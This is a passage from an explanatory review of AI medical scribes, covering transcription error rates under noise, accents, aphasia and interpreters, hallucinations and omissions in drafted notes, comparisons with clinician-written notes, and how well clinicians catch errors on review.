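| Audiobooks, read aloud | Whisper large-v3 | 2.0% | Borodin and colleagues |
| The same audiobooks | Whisper large-v3 | 3.5% | Zolkepli |
| Narrated orthodontic records | Best commercial product | 5.4% | O´Kane and colleagues |
| Interviews with people without aphasia | Six commercial services | 7% on average | Mei and colleagues |
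| Everyday Malaysian speech | Whisper large-v3 | 31.8% | Zolkepli |
| Breast cancer team meetings | Amazon Transcribe Medical | 36% | *Development and Feasibility Evaluation of an Edge AI as Medical Device System* |

The first two rows give different results for the same model and recordings. The most likely reason is that the researchers prepared the text differently before counting. Mei and colleagues showed that this can change which system does better. Whisper beat Amazon's service when they kept hesitations and repeated words in the text, but Amazon's did better when they removed them.

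She may instead mean the accuracy of facts in the finished note. Menz, Scarfo and colleagues (2026) write in *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* that studies of commercial scribes most often report accuracy between 82% and 98%, which would put her figure at the top of the range. Their own experimental scribe reached 98% with video, but it still made 46 errors in 100 interviews about medication, including recording a patient with a prawn allergy as having no known allergies. So 98% is believable for a good product in a quiet room but optimistic for an emergency department. Al-Hashimi is right that someone has to proofread even when accuracy reaches 98%.

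### Noise, distance and masks

Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond WER*, tested how background noise affects the final note. They mixed recorded noise at three levels into 272 simulated consultations in English, transcribed every version with Whisper large-v3 and used the same language model to turn each transcript into a structured record. Only the noise differed between versions of a consultation. A second language model compared the records with references that physicians had checked, and rated a record unsafe if it contained an error that could plausibly put the patient at greater risk.

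Steady noise from offices, cafeterias and traffic barely changed the word error rate. At the mildest noise level, it rose by 0.71 percentage points, from 16.5% to 17.3%. But the share of unsafe records nearly doubled, from 13.6% to about 27%.

The transcripts show how so few extra errors could do this. One patient could climb three or four flights of stairs before getting breathless, but the noisy version changed this to three or four steps. Two hours of pain became two days, and a patient's statement, "I don't see that larger circular rash", lost the word "don't". Each error affects only one or two words out of hundreds but could change what a doctor does next.

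Background speech was far worse. Even at the mildest level, with the consultation about 30 times as powerful as the background, 67% of the records were unsafe. At the loudest level, the word error rate reached 55%. In one transcript, a patient's remark about an aching ankle continued with a question about blood in the stool and the words "I take Metformin". Elsayed's original worry that the words of a nurse outside the room might end up in her record is therefore realistic.

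The exact percentages may not carry over to a commercial scribe, because Jiang and colleagues added the noise by computer, relied on an AI model to judge safety, and ran Whisper in a simple set-up that a vendor would probably improve on. The comparison between quiet and noisy versions is more robust, because each consultation served as its own control. The comparison also means that a vendor's word error rate, even one measured in noise, is a poor guide to safety. *Development and Feasibility Evaluation of an Edge AI as Medical Device System* found something similar with recordings of real meetings, where settings that lowered the overall error rate did not consistently preserve more clinical terms.

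Distance from the microphone weakens a voice relative to the noise and adds echo from the walls, but there is less direct evidence on its effect. Zolkepli searched transcripts from several collections of recordings for invented or endlessly repeated text, and found it in 2.94% of clips from meetings recorded with distant microphones, compared with 0.01% of clips of carefully read speech. People in meetings also interrupt each other and speak less clearly, so distance explains only part of that gap. Masks muffle the high frequencies that carry many consonants. A Veterans Health Administration comparison of scribes included masks, noise and accents.

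### Accents, race and speech disorders

The best evidence on speech disorders comes from Mei and colleagues, who tested six commercial services on interviews with 321 people with aphasia and 216 without. Every service had a higher error rate for speakers with aphasia, by 6 to 10 percentage points. Rev AI had the lowest error rates, 12% for speakers with aphasia and 6% for the others, and Microsoft had the highest, 17% and 9%. Although the paper came out in June 2026, the transcripts date from October 2023, and at least one of the companies has since replaced its model, so the size of the gap may have changed.

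The average for all people with aphasia combines widely different error rates. The rate was 13% for people who speak fluently but choose wrong words, 21% for those who struggle to produce words, and about 31% for those with global aphasia, the most severe form. The best product also depended on the patient. Whisper ranked third of the six for the mildest form and last for the most severe.

A clinic also has to decide what counts as a correct transcript. Six people with aphasia told the researchers that they preferred a version without their false starts and repetitions, because it came closest to what they meant. A speech therapist following a patient's recovery may need the hesitations that this version removes. Whisper sometimes deletes repeated words without being instructed to.

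In the same test, the error rate was also 4.9 points higher for African American speakers than for white speakers, with the other measured factors held equal. The recordings have no systematic information on dialect, so the researchers could not separate its effect from other differences between the groups. O'Kane and colleagues also report higher error rates for Black patients than for white patients, and the gap varied between systems.

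Findings on accents conflict. O'Kane and colleagues cite higher error rates among non-native English speakers, whereas the dental test that Dental Tribune reported found only a minor link between accent and errors. One possible reason is that dentists dictating records speak more carefully than patients describing pain. Mixing languages is a harder problem than accent. Whisper large-v3 had an error rate of 31.8% on the recordings Zolkepli used from Malaysia, where a single sentence may mix Malay, English, Mandarin and Tamil.

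### When an interpreter is in the room

When a visit involves an interpreter, an AI scribe has to process two languages and two versions of each remark. For *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) wrote five scenes in Spanish and English containing 20 deliberate interpreting errors. Three medical students acted out the scenes, and in August 2025 the team played the recordings to two commercial scribes. One scribe carried 11 of the errors (55%) into its notes and the other carried 12 (60%). With only 20 errors tested, this difference doesn't show that either product is better.

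Whether the scribes repeated an error depended much more on whose words the interpreter had changed. They repeated 8 and 10 out of 10 errors in the English version of what the patient said, but only 3 and 2 out of 10 in the Spanish version of what the clinician said.

Rabotin and colleagues did not compare the scribes with a human note-taker. A doctor who speaks no Spanish would have written down all ten errors in the interpreter's version of the patient's words, since she would have had nothing else to go on. One scribe did better, recording a child's wheezing and the yellow crust on a rash, both of which the interpreter had left out when translating from Spanish.

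A scribe can also cause problems by ignoring the interpreter. In one scene, the clinician recommends two Tylenol tablets every six hours, but the interpreter says every four. Both notes recorded six hours. The researchers counted this, correctly under their definition, as an error that the scribes had not repeated. But the patient goes home with a different instruction from the one in the record, and the next doctor has no way to notice.

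In another scene, the clinician asks about black stools or bright red blood, but the interpreter asks only about the blood. The patient answers no, and both notes record that the patient denied having black stools. Without borderline cases like this, the rates fall to 45% and 55%. The team had only the finished notes, so they could not tell whether speech recognition had failed to transcribe the Spanish or the language model had discarded it in favour of the English.

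### What nobody says aloud

Even perfect speech recognition would miss a tablet box that the patient holds up while saying "I take one of these at night". Menz and colleagues built a scribe that uses video as well as sound, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro model and a pair of camera glasses. Ten pharmacists recorded 110 simulated interviews about a patient's medication. The team used ten of the interviews to refine the model's instructions and the other 100 to test it.

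The scribe got 98% of 2,160 items right with video and 81% with only the sound from the same recordings. Omissions accounted for nearly all of the gap, with 10 when the scribe had video and 358 when it did not. Accuracy on a medicine's strength and form, which people tend to read off the box and seldom say aloud, was 97% with video and 28% without. Both versions scored 99% on the reason a patient takes a drug, which people do say aloud.

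The test favoured video because every simulated patient had the packages to hand, with freshly printed labels and good light, and the team refined its instructions only on video recordings. Real patients often leave their tablets at home. Using video also introduced errors, such as a 145 mg tablet being read as 160 mg. Still, the result shows a kind of omission that better microphones or speech recognition cannot fix. A doctor with an ordinary scribe can avoid some of these omissions by reading the label aloud.

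### Testing a scribe on its own patients

For this step, Elsayed mainly proposes that clinics test the software in their own rooms with several people talking, and check whether it works equally well across accents, languages and speech disorders. She cites no evidence that this testing reduces errors in clinics' records, and she calls for research in real clinics to find out.

There is good evidence that such tests would reveal faults that a general benchmark misses. Borodin and colleagues retrained part of a small Whisper model to output nothing when nobody speaks. On 300 new clips without speech, the share with invented words fell from 91.7% to 3.3%. But the retrained model also wrote nothing for 8.0% of clean speech clips, 38.7% of clips with accented speech and 42.7% of noisy speech clips. A hospital that tested it only with clear-spoken staff in a quiet office would have missed most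 of these omissions.

Good results in one language can also hide failures in others. Zolkepli found that a version of Whisper adapted to Malay matched the original on English audiobooks, with 3.5% of words wrong. But on a typical language among the 58 he tested, the adapted version made more errors than there were characters in the correct text.

A clinic's own test has to be fairly large to be reassuring. If staff read out 100 drug names and the scribe gets them all right, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 names without a mistake, and the clinic would need that many again for each accent or speech disorder it wants to check separately. A small practice could reasonably focus on the drugs it prescribes most and on pairs of names that sound alike.

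The test result also goes out of date because vendors often update their models without announcing it, as Rabotin and colleagues point out about their own test. Elsayed wants monitoring after launch to include set error limits that trigger a correction when the scribe exceeds them. A clinic that keeps its test recordings can replay them to the scribe every few months and compare the new notes with the earlier ones.

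## From transcript to draft note

The transcript of a visit contains far more text than a note can hold. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 write notes from mock primary care consultations in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. The transcripts averaged 110 sentences and the notes 29. One sentence in a note can combine several remarks, but the model still has to leave out most of what people said.

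*From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* (Kuhn, 2026) explains to clinicians how the software drafts a note. The software splits the transcript into words and pieces of words and turns each piece into numbers, so that the model can calculate how the pieces relate. The model then writes the note one piece at a time, much as speech recognition writes a transcript, but it bases each choice on its instructions, the transcript and the note so far. It usually receives only the text, so it can't detect a long pause before a patient says "no, I'm fine".

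The model's instructions largely determine what stays in the note. Asgari and colleagues published theirs, and one version tells the model to act as a medical office assistant and add nothing that the transcript doesn't mention. It supplies the four-part SOAP template used in medicine: subjective (what the patient reports), objective (measurements and examination findings), assessment (what the doctor thinks is wrong) and plan. The note must include every important negative, such as the absence of fever, and always record whether the patient has drug allergies. The model must also be both "ultra-concise" and "highly detailed", so it has to balance brevity against detail throughout the note.

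Which details are relevant also depends on the diagnosis the doctor has in mind, which she may never say aloud. In *Ambient Scribe Technology in Simulated Patient Encounters Across Specialties* (Brunner, Morrissey and colleagues, 2026), 16 specialists tried two scribes on actors playing patients. A cardiologist who had asked about every illicit drug found no mention of those questions in the draft, and pointed out that a later reader might assume nobody had asked. A neurologist complained that the drafts named multiple sclerosis outright when the doctor was still weighing it against Lyme disease and two other conditions.

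### A constructed example

The following visit and draft are invented. A 61-year-old man tells his doctor that he has been coughing for three weeks, since his sister's wedding. "No blood or anything," he says, "but I've been sleeping in the armchair because I can't breathe lying flat." He takes lisinopril every morning for his blood pressure. The doctor listens to his chest and makes no comment. Then she says, "Let's get an X-ray and some blood tests today. Don't stop the lisinopril before we have the results."

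The scribe transcribes every word correctly and produces this draft:

> Subjective: Cough for three weeks. No blood. Takes lisinopril every morning for high blood pressure.
>
> Objective: Lungs clear.
>
> Plan: Chest X-ray and blood tests today. Stop lisinopril until results are available.

The draft omits the man's breathlessness when lying flat, which can be a sign of heart failure. Without it, the note describes only a lingering cough. Leaving out the wedding was reasonable, unless other guests now have the same cough.

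"Lungs clear" is a hallucination. The doctor may well have heard clear lungs, but she didn't say so. The template has a heading for examination findings, and notes about coughs often have this phrase under it. The specialists in Brunner's test also found invented examination findings, and a draft that listed allergies as "none" when nobody had asked about them.

In the plan, "don't stop" has become "stop". Doctors often stop lisinopril when it causes a cough, a well-known side effect, so the wrong instruction is also the more familiar one. Asgari and colleagues classified 56 of the 191 hallucinations they found as negations, which contradicted what someone had said in the consultation and mostly appeared in the plan.

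### The Veterans Health Administration study

Ashok Reddy and colleagues at the Veterans Health Administration, which provides health care to American veterans, gave the same recordings to AI scribes and to clinicians and compared the notes. They published the results in *Annals of Internal Medicine* on 17 April 2026.

The team recorded five primary care visits with trained actors as patients. Eleven AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from the audio. According to UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026), the clinicians included physicians, pharmacists and nurse care managers, and 30 raters scored the notes without knowing who or what had written them. Federal Practitioner reports three human notes and six raters for each visit. Three notes for each of five visits would need only 15 writers, not 18, and the news accounts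 don't explain the difference.

The raters judged the clinical notes using the modified PDQI-9, a scale with up to five points for each of ten qualities: accurate, thorough, useful, organised, comprehensible, succinct, synthesised, internally consistent, free from hallucination and free from bias. "Synthesised" means the note reflects an understanding of the patient's condition.

Human notes scored higher for every visit. Awesome Capital's *Physicians Beat AI Scribes on Clinical Note Quality, Study Shows* (2026), a reposted news report, gives all five pairs of scores.

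| Visit | Recording | Human notes | AI notes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acute low back pain | Background noise | 43.8 | 20.3 | 23.5 |
| Chest pain | Patient and clinician masked | 42.2 | 34.8 | 7.4 |
| Heart failure, with a nurse | No added difficulty | 38.4 | 32.8 | 5.6 |
| Pharmacy consultation | Patient with an accent | 39.6 | 36.3 | 3.3 |
| New patient with diabetes | Both with accents | 41.8 | 38.7 | 3.1 |

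Most news reports quoted the score of 20.3 for back pain, about two points out of five for each quality, but that score is not typical. That one visit accounts for more than half of the total gap, and without it the average difference falls from 8.6 points to 4.9. The low score fits what Jiang and colleagues found when they added noise to consultations, but the back pain visit was the only noisy recording, so nobody can separate the effect of the noise from that of the case.

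The scribes also trailed by 5.6 points on the heart failure visit, which had no noise, masks or accents, so poor sound doesn't fully explain the gaps. The two visits with accents had the smallest gaps, and neither gap was statistically significant. This gives little support to Elsayed's warning about accents, but two scripts performed by actors are a small test.

HealthDay's *Lower Quality Scores Seen for AI Versus Human Generated Visit Notes* (2026) reports that AI notes trailed human notes most on thoroughness (by 1.23 points out of five), organisation (1.06) and usefulness (1.03). They trailed by 0.9 on freedom from hallucination. So the raters marked the AI notes down at least as much for omissions and poor organisation as for made-up content.

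The team could not interpret results for individual products because of its contracts with the vendors. An average of 20.3 might mean that all eleven notes were equally poor, or that a few scribes produced usable notes despite the noise while several produced almost nothing usable. A hospital choosing a product would need to know how each one performed.

The human writers had an advantage because they worked from recordings, without the pressures of a real clinic. But the study included no professional scribes, who might have scored higher. The raters also saw the AI notes unedited, whereas in practice a doctor should correct the draft before signing it. Reddy and colleagues conclude that clinicians should treat the output as a draft to review and edit.

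Aaron Tierney and Kristine Lee of the Permanente Medical Group, whose doctors have used scribes in millions of visits, wrote the accompanying editorial. They want tests in real clinics and a clear statement of how much each quality matters. The scale's equal weighting of all ten qualities is a weakness, because a wrong dose might lower a note's score no more than a rambling layout would.

### Counting errors

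Anderson, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, both counted errors and rated quality. They played recordings of 14 simulated visits to four commercial scribes and one free one, running on a phone about a foot from the loudspeaker in a quiet room. Clinical experts had listed the key facts for each visit, and the researchers marked each fact as correct, partly correct, wrong or missing.

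On average, the scribes got 26.3% of the key facts wrong or left them out, which came to 16.4 errors per note. About three-quarters of the errors were omissions. The paper gives a 95% confidence interval of 9 to 11 errors per note, which cannot be right for an average of 16.4. Perhaps the interval is for the median, and a few very bad notes pull the average up.

Two clinicians judged that an average of 3.0 errors per note (range 0 to 21) could cause moderate to severe harm if left uncorrected. The free product averaged 6.2 and the four commercial products between 1.4 and 3.0, so the average for the commercial products alone is about 2.2.

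Two products left out a pregnant patient's aspirin allergy. In a case of pneumonia with sepsis, the doctor said she was admitting the patient immediately and starting an intravenous antibiotic at a stated dose. The free product wrote that admission would be considered and that antibiotics would start only if tests confirmed an infection. The clinicians rated only this error as potentially fatal.

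All five products correctly recorded the same 36% of the facts and missed or garbled the same 4%, so at least one product was right about 96% of them, though not always the same product. Transcription errors explain little of these differences, since only about a fifth of them reached the notes. One product made more than three times as many transcription errors as the best two, yet its notes had the fewest potentially harmful errors.

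Overall quality ratings can hide wrong or missing facts. On the original nine-item PDQI-9, which has a maximum score of 45, the product with the fewest wrong or missing facts scored 35.0, while another with noticeably more scored 39.4. The free product scored 32.3 even though it failed on 46% of the facts.

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot with real patients at the University of California, Davis, in July and August 2024. Thirty-one physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and assessed 356 of the drafts with a short survey. They reported omissions in 18% of these drafts, hallucinations in 11.5%, real remarks that the scribe had wrongly included or credited to the wrong person in 9.3%, and bias in four drafts (1.1%).

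The physicians rated each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could do if it stayed in the note. In a level 2 error, a draft listed a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's. At level 4, one draft included an instruction for a patient with ankle pain to start aspirin, which was not the plan, and another wrongly listed a patient as having diabetes. Nineteen drafts (5.3%) had an error at level 4 or 5.

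Taylor and colleagues report that 94.7% of the assessed notes were free from significant errors, which leaves 5.3% with a potentially serious error. At that rate, about 400 of all 7,545 drafts would have contained such an error in two months. The sample can't establish that number, because the physicians were volunteers and most assessed fewer than the 20 drafts requested.

Asgari and colleagues tested the drafting step alone. They ran 18 experiments, each with the same 25 mock consultations, and changed the instructions or the order of the steps between experiments. Fifty doctors helped check the 450 notes. Each note went to two of them, who compared it with its transcript sentence by sentence, and a senior clinician settled disagreements.

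The doctors found hallucinations in 191 of 12,999 note sentences, or 1.47%. The notes wrongly left out 1,712 of the 49,590 transcript sentences, or 3.45%. The doctors called an error major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. 44% of the hallucinations were major, compared with 17% of the omissions.

### Why the rates differ

The 1.47% rate can't be compared directly with the 11.5% and 26.3% rates because they count different things. Converting them to errors per note makes them easier to compare. *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro, 2025) reports another test, in which medical residents acted out visits and then checked the drafts produced by two commercial products.

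| Source | Who judged, and against what | Published rate | Errors per note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor and colleagues | Treating physicians, usually from memory | Omissions in 18% of notes, hallucinations in 11.5% | 0.4 |
| Biro | Residents who had just played the doctor | At least one error in 70% of notes | 2.9 |
| Asgari and colleagues | Two doctors, against the transcript | 1.47% of note sentences hallucinated, 3.45% of transcript sentences omitted | 4.2 |
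| Anderson and colleagues | Researchers, against a list of key facts | 26.3% of key facts wrong or missing | 16.4 |

The highest figure is about 40 times the lowest. Differences between the products and the visits explain some of that gap, but differences in how the notes were judged probably explain more. Anderson and colleagues used lists of about 60 facts per visit, so every missing detail counted. Physicians in the California pilot could report each type of error only once per draft, and an omission counted only if they would have included the information themselves. They filled in the survey a median of about four hours after the visit, when they might have forgotten the same details the scribe had left out.

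Counting by sentence also makes errors look rare. In a 29-sentence note, a hallucination rate of 1.47% means about 0.4 hallucinations per note. If they occurred independently, roughly one note in three would contain at least one. The omission rate also looks small because Asgari and colleagues divided the omissions by all the sentences in the transcript, including the greetings and small talk that a good note should leave out.

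Omissions were the most common error in all four studies. Where researchers reported severity by error type, hallucinations were more likely than omissions to be serious. In the California pilot, physicians gave one of the two highest severity ratings to 9 of 41 hallucinations, compared with 7 of 64 omissions.

### Instructions, newer models and longer notes

A vendor can change these rates considerably by rewriting the model's instructions. In one of Asgari and colleagues' comparisons, the new instructions were to include all important negatives and to write "unknown" where the transcript didn't give a problem's status. Across 25 notes, major omissions fell from 24 to 10 and major hallucinations from 4 to 1.

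The researchers also had the model extract a list of facts from the transcript and then write the note from the list. This change sounded just as sensible, but major hallucinations rose from 4 to 25 and major omissions from 24 to 47 compared with the earlier of those two versions. A vendor could make a change like this in a routine update, and the doctor would see no sign of it because the drafts would still be well written.

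In *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds*, Verma, Bains and colleagues (2026) gave transcripts of five simulated ward rounds to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with identical instructions. The newer model recorded 80% of the clinical facts accurately, compared with 69% for the older one, and omissions fell from 21.6% to 9.3%.

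The newer model's notes were also twice as long, at about 1,090 words against 535, and the share of content that nobody had mentioned rose from 1.3% to 3.9%. With only five cases, this increase could be due to chance. But the team noticed that a template with a heading for each organ system made the models more likely to fill empty sections. One note discussed the likely cause of a patient's anaemia and ruled out a transfusion, though the doctors on the round had talked about neither. A longer draft may therefore omit less but contain more invented content, and it takes longer to check.

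The two Claude models and most of the products in these tests are now old. Anderson and colleagues ran their tests between December 2024 and February 2025, and Asgari and colleagues used a version of GPT-4 from June 2023. Today's scribes may well leave out less than the tested systems did.

### When AI notes match or beat human ones

*Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* (Palm, Manikantan and colleagues, 2025) reports a much more favourable result than Reddy's team did. For each of 97 real outpatient visits in five specialties, the Suki scribe and a physician in that specialty each wrote a note from the same recording and transcript. Two reviewers scored both notes without knowing which was which.

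The physicians' notes averaged 4.25 out of 5 and the AI notes 4.20. Overall, the reviewers preferred the AI note 47% of the time and the physician's 39%. They found the AI notes more thorough (4.22 against 3.80) but much wordier, and reported hallucinations in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the physicians' notes.

The researchers, some of whom worked for Suki, started with 930 visits and found only 126 eligible. They excluded recordings with identifying details, conversations in languages other than English, and audio too poor to transcribe, which removed some of the conditions that caused problems for the scribes in Reddy's test. For each specialty, one physician wrote all the comparison notes. In obstetrics and gynaecology, the two reviewers preferred the physician's notes 88% and 65% of the time, which could be because that physician writes good notes.

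Thoroughness was the AI notes' greatest advantage in this study but their greatest weakness in Reddy's. The choice of products and recordings may explain the conflict. Palm and colleagues tested only Suki's scribe, on usable audio, while Reddy's team averaged the results of eleven scribes, some of which may have been much worse than Suki's.

*Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, an outpatient trial evaluation, found that AI notes scored higher than clinicians' notes, at 37.06 against 34.6 out of 40. The clinicians' notes were slightly more accurate, but the AI notes were better organised and more thorough. The comparison used notes from the clinic's ordinary practice, which are closer to what a scribe would replace than the unhurried notes in Reddy's study, but it covered only 18 pairs.

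Results from emergency departments are mixed. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* compared the Abridge scribe with human scribes, people whose job is to write the notes, across 710 visits. Abridge's notes were similar in quality for adult patients but lower in quality for children.

Asgari and colleagues cite earlier research in which clinicians' notes averaged one error and four omissions each, and they write that their best versions did better. They compared only the model's major errors with all the errors in the human notes, which isn't a fair comparison. The claim still holds with minor errors included, as one of their best versions made about 2.2 omissions and 0.1 hallucinations per note. But they had refined the instructions on the same 25 consultations that they used for scoring, so new consultations would probably give worse results.

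Verma and colleagues cite an intensive care study in which trainee doctors' written notes for the morning round lacked 22.9% of the relevant data, and their spoken presentations lacked 42.4%. The first figure is close to the 26.3% that Anderson and colleagues found for AI scribes, but the two have different baselines. The trainees were selecting from a whole patient record, whereas the scribes only had to keep what was said in a conversation of about 13 minutes.

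With clear audio, a good AI scribe can produce a draft that reviewers like as much as a physician's, and the evidence doesn't show that AI scribes are generally worse than clinicians at writing notes. The case against relying on the drafts is stronger when the room is noisy or the buyer doesn't know the product's own error rate.

### How the patient's story changes

All these measurements cover facts and qualities of a note that clinicians can score. Researchers at Edinburgh and Durham are instead concerned with the account of the patient that remains after the software selects what to keep.

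The Edinburgh team, led by Lucas Seuren, reviewed research on how health services introduce scribes. According to the University of Edinburgh, AI summaries tend to put clinical information first, sometimes giving less space to patients' own accounts of being ill. Medical Economics' *AI scribes fail to note patient experiences, U.K. review finds* (2026) adds that the notes leave out patients' values and worries, as well as the chat at the start of a visit, from which a clinician can learn a lot. The transcript also omits silences, which may mean that the patient is uncomfortable or unsure.

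The Durham argument comes from a viewpoint article in *The Lancet* by Kirsten Ostherr, Eivind Engebretsen and Angela Woods, who call scribes "narrative technologies". According to Durham University's summary, patients tell doctors about their feelings, their circumstances and what they think is causing the illness, and these details often matter to decisions about care. A system that favours standard wording and biomedical relevance may leave them out. The note it produces then stays in the record for years and influences how later clinicians understand and treat the patient.

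In the constructed example, even a correct draft would probably include "breathless when lying flat" but leave out the armchair. The next doctor would have the medical fact but would not learn how the man had been coping at night, or think to ask why he had waited three weeks.

Asgari and colleagues' published instructions show how a vendor can build this selection into a product. The model must write from the physician's perspective and use "single words, not sentences". In an earlier version, it must not give a cause for any condition "unless explicitly specified by the Physician". This rule sensibly guards against invented diagnoses, but followed literally, it also excludes the patient's own explanation, which the Durham authors want to preserve.

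Doctors were cutting patients' stories down to four headings long before AI scribes. Seuren and colleagues say that one question still to study is how the scribes compare with existing ways of writing notes. They also acknowledge that their analysis of risks rests largely on editorials and opinion pieces. Only 13 of the 27 articles they reviewed were empirical. An AI scribe could preserve more of the story than a busy doctor would. One gastroenterologist in Brunner's test expected it to record answers that would otherwise go undocumented, and neurologists valued being able to look at the patient while they talked.

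The closest thing to a measurement is the PDQI-9's item for thoroughness, which Palm and colleagues define as documenting "all the issues of importance to the patient". The AI notes scored higher on this item in their study and lower in Reddy's. In both studies, clinicians decided what was important to the patient. Tierney and Lee ask researchers in their editorial to include patients' own views in future assessments.

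## Review by the clinician

Elsayed told the University of Cincinnati that human review should ensure the whole text is "exactly what has been spoken", but the minimum review in her paper covers only essentials such as medications, problems, the plan and key negatives. Checking the whole text could take longer than writing the note by hand, while the minimum review leaves out parts of the note where scribes are known to make mistakes.

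### Reading everything or checking the essentials

A doctor can check a draft note against her memory of the visit, the transcript or the recording. Replaying a 15-minute visit takes 15 minutes. Reading a 1,500-word transcript takes about six minutes at an ordinary speed of 240 words a minute, so a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would spend about two hours reading transcripts, plus the time needed to read the draft notes.

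Reading only the note is faster but still takes time. In a three-month pilot of the Abridge scribe at a medical group in Hawaii, frequent users' progress notes averaged 6,121 characters, or roughly 1,000 words, which take about four minutes to read (Harvey, Morita and colleagues, 2026, *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*).

Taken literally, "exactly what has been spoken" is also a standard doctors' own notes don't meet. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, used AI models to compare 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections with the transcripts of the visits. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, with averages of 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. A more realistic aim for a full review is a note that contains nothing false and leaves out nothing important.

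The minimum check is practical, probably taking a minute or two per note, but it can miss errors. In the invented cough visit from the previous section, a doctor who checks the plan has a good chance of noticing that "don't stop the lisinopril" has become "stop lisinopril". She could easily miss "lungs clear" under the examination heading and the omission of breathlessness from the history.

The same team's *One note in three* (2026) identifies other parts of the note to check. The researchers put 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes and used AI models to search the notes for errors, and clinicians checked samples of the results. The largest group of errors was missing or wrong information about allergies and medications. Two of the three products also wrote up physical examinations for telephone consultations. In one of these calls, the clinician said that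 an examination was impossible, but the note still described the patient's rash under "physical examination".

Elsayed's examples don't include allergies or examination findings, but a hospital could add both to its minimum check with little extra work. Doctors who correct an error also need to look for repeats of it, because 32% of the facts in Fox and colleagues' test notes appeared in more than one place. A doctor who changes Risperdal to Restoril in the medication list may leave Risperdal in the paragraph above it.

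### How many errors get through

The number of errors that reach the record depends on the draft and on the reviewer:

errors left = errors in draft × (1 − share caught)

Suppose a doctor's drafts contain 100 errors a month and she catches 60% of them, so 40 reach the record. The vendor then releases a version that makes only 50 errors a month. If she comes to trust it and catches only 20% of them, 40 errors still reach the record.

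Automation complacency can cause this kind of drop, because careful reading seldom finds anything serious. In the University of California, Davis pilot, physicians reported a potentially serious error in about one draft in 19, so a doctor might read 18 drafts closely without finding one.

An experiment described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?* shows how strong the effect can be. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

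| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of these mammograms wrong. The radiologists could look at the image, whereas a doctor reviewing a draft often has only her memory of the visit. But she took part in the conversation, and she is checking statements about it rather than making a difficult diagnosis. The review found no study that directly tested whether generative AI's fluent writing makes people more likely to accept its mistakes.

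In an experiment that Joshua Biro's team published in 2025, physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients in which the researchers had planted errors. According to Fox and colleagues, the physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the errors.

Human review works much better on speech recognition errors than on language model errors. O'Kane and colleagues cite research in which it reduced clinically significant errors in notes made with speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. One likely reason for the difference is that speech recognition often produces words that make no sense in context, while a language model's mistakes usually read well.

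Neither result comes from clinicians reviewing an AI scribe's notes of their own visits, so both are imperfect comparisons. A hospital that assumes its doctors will catch 90% of the errors is relying on the more favourable one.

### Why omissions are hard to spot

A clinician reviewing a draft can see a false statement and question it. Meijer and de Jong, the cardiologists whose scribe replaced a drug's name with "plant care", once found "Advice: continue chemotherapy" in a draft after a patient had described their cancer history. A cardiologist is likely to notice that line because cardiologists don't prescribe chemotherapy.

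When the draft leaves something out, nothing on the screen looks wrong, so the doctor has to remember what belongs in the note and notice that it is missing. If she opens the draft after seeing four more patients, she may have forgotten the same detail. O'Kane and colleagues give this as the reason omissions may be particularly difficult to find.

The claim that clinicians miss omissions more often than false statements in scribe notes is plausible but unproven. In the experiment with planted errors, physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors. They were answering written messages, though, so they could presumably reread what the patient had asked, which a doctor can't do after a conversation unless she opens the transcript.

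In the test by Anderson and colleagues, about three-quarters of the errors in drafts were omissions. Even if doctors caught omissions at the same rate as other errors, omissions would still make up about three-quarters of the errors in signed notes.

### What clinicians change, and how long it takes

Most doctors change little in the AI's draft. In the California pilot, Taylor and colleagues had the vendor's editing figures for 960 notes. The median note had 9.0% of its words changed, and 14.9% of the notes had no edits. The average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% across individual physicians.

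The Hawaii pilot gave similar results, although the clinicians judged their own editing. Harvey and colleagues report that, in a sample of 494 notes, 83.6% needed changes to less than a quarter of the text, including 21.1% that needed none. Another 2.6% needed changes to at least three-quarters.

Clinicians in *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) also differed widely in how much they edited their drafts. Four (1.9%) accepted them almost unchanged, while 28 (13.5%) changed theirs so much that they were probably restructuring whole drafts.

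These percentages are a poor measure of safety. Correcting Risperdal to Restoril in a 500-word note changes 0.2% of the words, while moving paragraphs around might change 40% without fixing any errors. Physicians in California reported no problems in 68% of the drafts they assessed, yet they edited 85% of the notes for which the vendor had figures. The two samples differ, but the gap suggests that much of the editing reflected preference. A doctor might also leave a draft unedited because she read it carefully and it was good, or because she never read it and missed its errors.

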